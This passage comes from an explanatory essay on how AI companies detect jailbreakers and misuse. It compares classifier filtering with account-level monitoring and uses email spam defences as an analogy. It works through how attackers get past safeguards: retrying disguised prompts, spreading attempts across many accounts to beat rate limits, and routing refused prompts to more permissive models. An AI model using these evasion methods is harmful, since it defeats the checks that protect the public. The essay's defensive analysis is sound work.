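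Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement. The 0.38% came from a small sample, and when Cunningham and colleagues measured a system of the older type, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third.

The counts of serious holes are too small to rank the newer designs. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.75 holes on average, and testers would find one or none about 48% of the time by chance. Even at the oldest design's rate, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different Claude models, and the rewards for testers changed.

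The low refusal rate is better supported. Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second check, and the system refuses about 500. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, which would put the false alarm rate below 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe and the classifier made more independent mistakes than two classifiers did.

### Failed attempts as a signal

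Few people find a working disguise on the first try. If the quiz site's classifiers stop 95% of disguised questions, a player who tries 50 spellings has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92% chance of getting at least one through. If the site suspends an account after three blocked messages, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95³ = 14%, even with the same classifiers.

A rate limit, which caps the number of messages in a given time, slows the search for a working attack without requiring the service to decide who is an attacker. Testers of Anthropic's older design made about 53,000 attempts for every serious hole they found. At ten attempts an hour, one account would need about 220 days to make that many, but a hundred accounts would need just over two days. Rate limits are therefore weak unless the service can also recognise accounts that are working together.

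During its public test, Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged and let participants keep trying to get past them. Anthropic said that in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers when someone found a way past them. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated violations among the reasons for banning an account. Anthropic has also looked for patterns that can't be seen in any single conversation, using Clio, a tool for analysing large numbers of conversations, and a method that summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries.

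### The cost to innocent users

Suppose the quiz site wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages. Someone who sends 200 harmless messages a month would have a 0.015% chance of three or more false alarms in that time, provided the classifier makes mistakes equally often for everyone. If a player's way of writing causes it to wrongly block 2% of their messages, that chance rises to 76%.

People who mix Hindi and English in Latin letters could have harmless messages blocked more often than other users, and so could chemists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Counting blocked messages therefore amplifies any bias in the classifier.

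Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so it doesn't measure jailbreaking.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 |
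| January to June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%. Neither figure shows how often bans in general are mistaken, because an innocent person may give up and open another account, while the owner of a thousand fake accounts has little reason to appeal.

Looking for repeated attempts also requires the service to keep records and link them to a person. Employees may read the conversations when they investigate, and governments can ask for them. Anthropic says it challenges overly broad requests and tells the affected users unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. Some business customers avoid this by agreeing with the provider that it will store none of their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries access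 to Claude used such an agreement to hide the researchers' questions.

### How email filters came to judge the sender

Email providers faced the same choice between examining words and examining senders, and they came to rely much more on senders. Misspelling "Cialis" as "Sialis" may get an email past a word filter, but it doesn't change the reputation of the computer that sent it.

A filter first has to verify where a message comes from, because anyone can type a false sender address. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks the sending computer against that list. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies with a key the domain publishes.

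Spammers can authenticate their mail too. eWeek argued that this helps the filters, since a spammer with a verified identity can acquire a bad reputation. In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain how Google's Gmail service kept such reputations in the 2000s. For each domain and internet address, Gmail counted the messages that its filters classified as spam or that users reported with the "Report Spam" button. It counted legitimate messages in the same way. If 950 of a sender's last 1,000 messages were spam, the next one probably is too, regardless of how "Cialis" is spelled in it. Gmail sent mail from the worst sources straight to the spam folder.

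Filters can also check the links in a message against a list of known spam sites. A spammer may disguise the product, but the customer still needs a working web address. Spammers can respond by disguising the address as well, as in the RiskChainBench messages.

The evidence on how much each method contributed is thin. Taylor and colleagues say that the layers overlap and give no figure for any of them. If two layers would each have caught the same message, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. The published figures measure narrower things:

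- Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75%, according to Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.
- In 2024 it introduced stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses, including a limit on how often recipients may report them as spam. tech360.tv reported a further 65% drop in unauthenticated messages that year, or 265 billion fewer.
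- Validity, a company that scores senders, found that those with the worst reputations sent 60% of messages in 2012 and 25% in a later survey. It attributes the change mainly to stricter blocking by email providers.

The Gmail figures count unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so the count falls when a newsletter starts signing its messages, even though nobody receives less mail. The figures do show that a large provider can make senders identify themselves, which reputation depends on. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, says that filters now treat senders according to the reputation of their address and domain and how recipients respond to their mail.

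Checking senders also produces false alarms. ACM Queue gives the example of a university that forwards mail for its former students. The forwarded message arrives from the university's computer, which isn't on the original sender's SPF list, so a legitimate message can fail the check.

Spammers adapted by opening thousands of accounts at free email services, so that their mail benefited from those services' good reputations. They paid people to solve the puzzles meant to keep out automated sign-ups, or tricked them into doing so.

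### What a spammer needs and what a jailbreaker needs

Spam is profitable only in bulk. *Damn Spam* (Specter, 2007) reported that more than a hundred billion unwanted messages a day were clogging computer networks. Suppose a spammer sends ten million messages and one recipient in 100,000 buys something, which makes 100 sales. A filter that stops 99.9% of the messages, the share Kumaran gives for Gmail, reduces this to one sale for every ten such campaigns. The spammer must then send far more mail to earn the same money, which makes the source easier to recognise.

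A jailbreaker facing an equally good filter needs about 1,000 attempts on average to succeed once, which is enough for someone who wants a single hateful picture or copied song. A filter that would ruin a spammer only delays this person, and the delay matters only if the service detects the failed attempts.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expert knowledge would need many detailed and correct answers to make a dangerous weapon. In a deliberately simple calculation, they assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting one at all ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This treats the steps as independent, but a disguise that works once may well work again, which is why the tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Someone without expert knowledge also can't easily tell whether an answer is right.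 Real attackers don't have the automatic grader that told participants in Anthropic's public test when they had succeeded.

Another difference is that spam reaches someone who doesn't want it and can report it, while a jailbreaker is often the only person who sees the model's answer. Other people can report the material once it reaches them. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), for instance, the investigation into a Cambodian scam network that used ChatGPT began with a lead from WhatsApp.

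### What companies have caught

The cases that AI companies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly involve organised groups, which are easier to detect from their accounts than from their wording. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company banned two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that requested short political comments and cartoons. A comment about electricity prices looks harmless by itself. The accounts' other requests, which included work reports about running fake profiles, revealed the operation, as did the X accounts that posted the results.

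Attempts to copy a model resemble spam most closely, because they need very many answers. Anthropic says Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, collected up to nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is over 800 a day per account, which is suspicious whatever the prompts contain. Anthropic looks for such patterns in account data and tries to trace them to an organisation, because banning accounts one at a time achieves little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to another pool.

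The different checks can support each other, as a case from May 2026 shows. Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application about making a virus more transmissible. The subject and a link to a military institute then led Anthropic to investigate the account. It found the hidden service for researchers in unsupported countries, banned the accounts involved and alerted other companies. The operator was back within days, and later changed the service so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

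Classifiers and account records can't settle every case. Anthropic's report also describes researchers who used Claude to help redesign toxins, apparently for medical purposes. Its classifier let most of this work through by design, because the same questions could help someone develop a new drug or a weapon. Anthropic concludes that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it has vetted. It already requires the users of some suspicious accounts to prove their identity. These checks resemble email authentication, but they demand much more of the user because they verify a person rather than a domain.

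All of these measures work only if users need an account. The same was true of the account blocks that removed most of the original posts that disappeared in the Weibo study.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer then can't see the prompts, check the answers or ban the user, and the user can weaken the refusal training directly instead of looking for a spelling that gets past it. OpenAI notes that the Chinese strategy for such influence operations favours locally run open-weight models. The remaining checks are in the places where people use the results. OpenAI also found a related network of fake X accounts that had apparently posted nothing written by its models, so it had no ChatGPT accounts to ban for those posts. X suspended at least some of the fake accounts.
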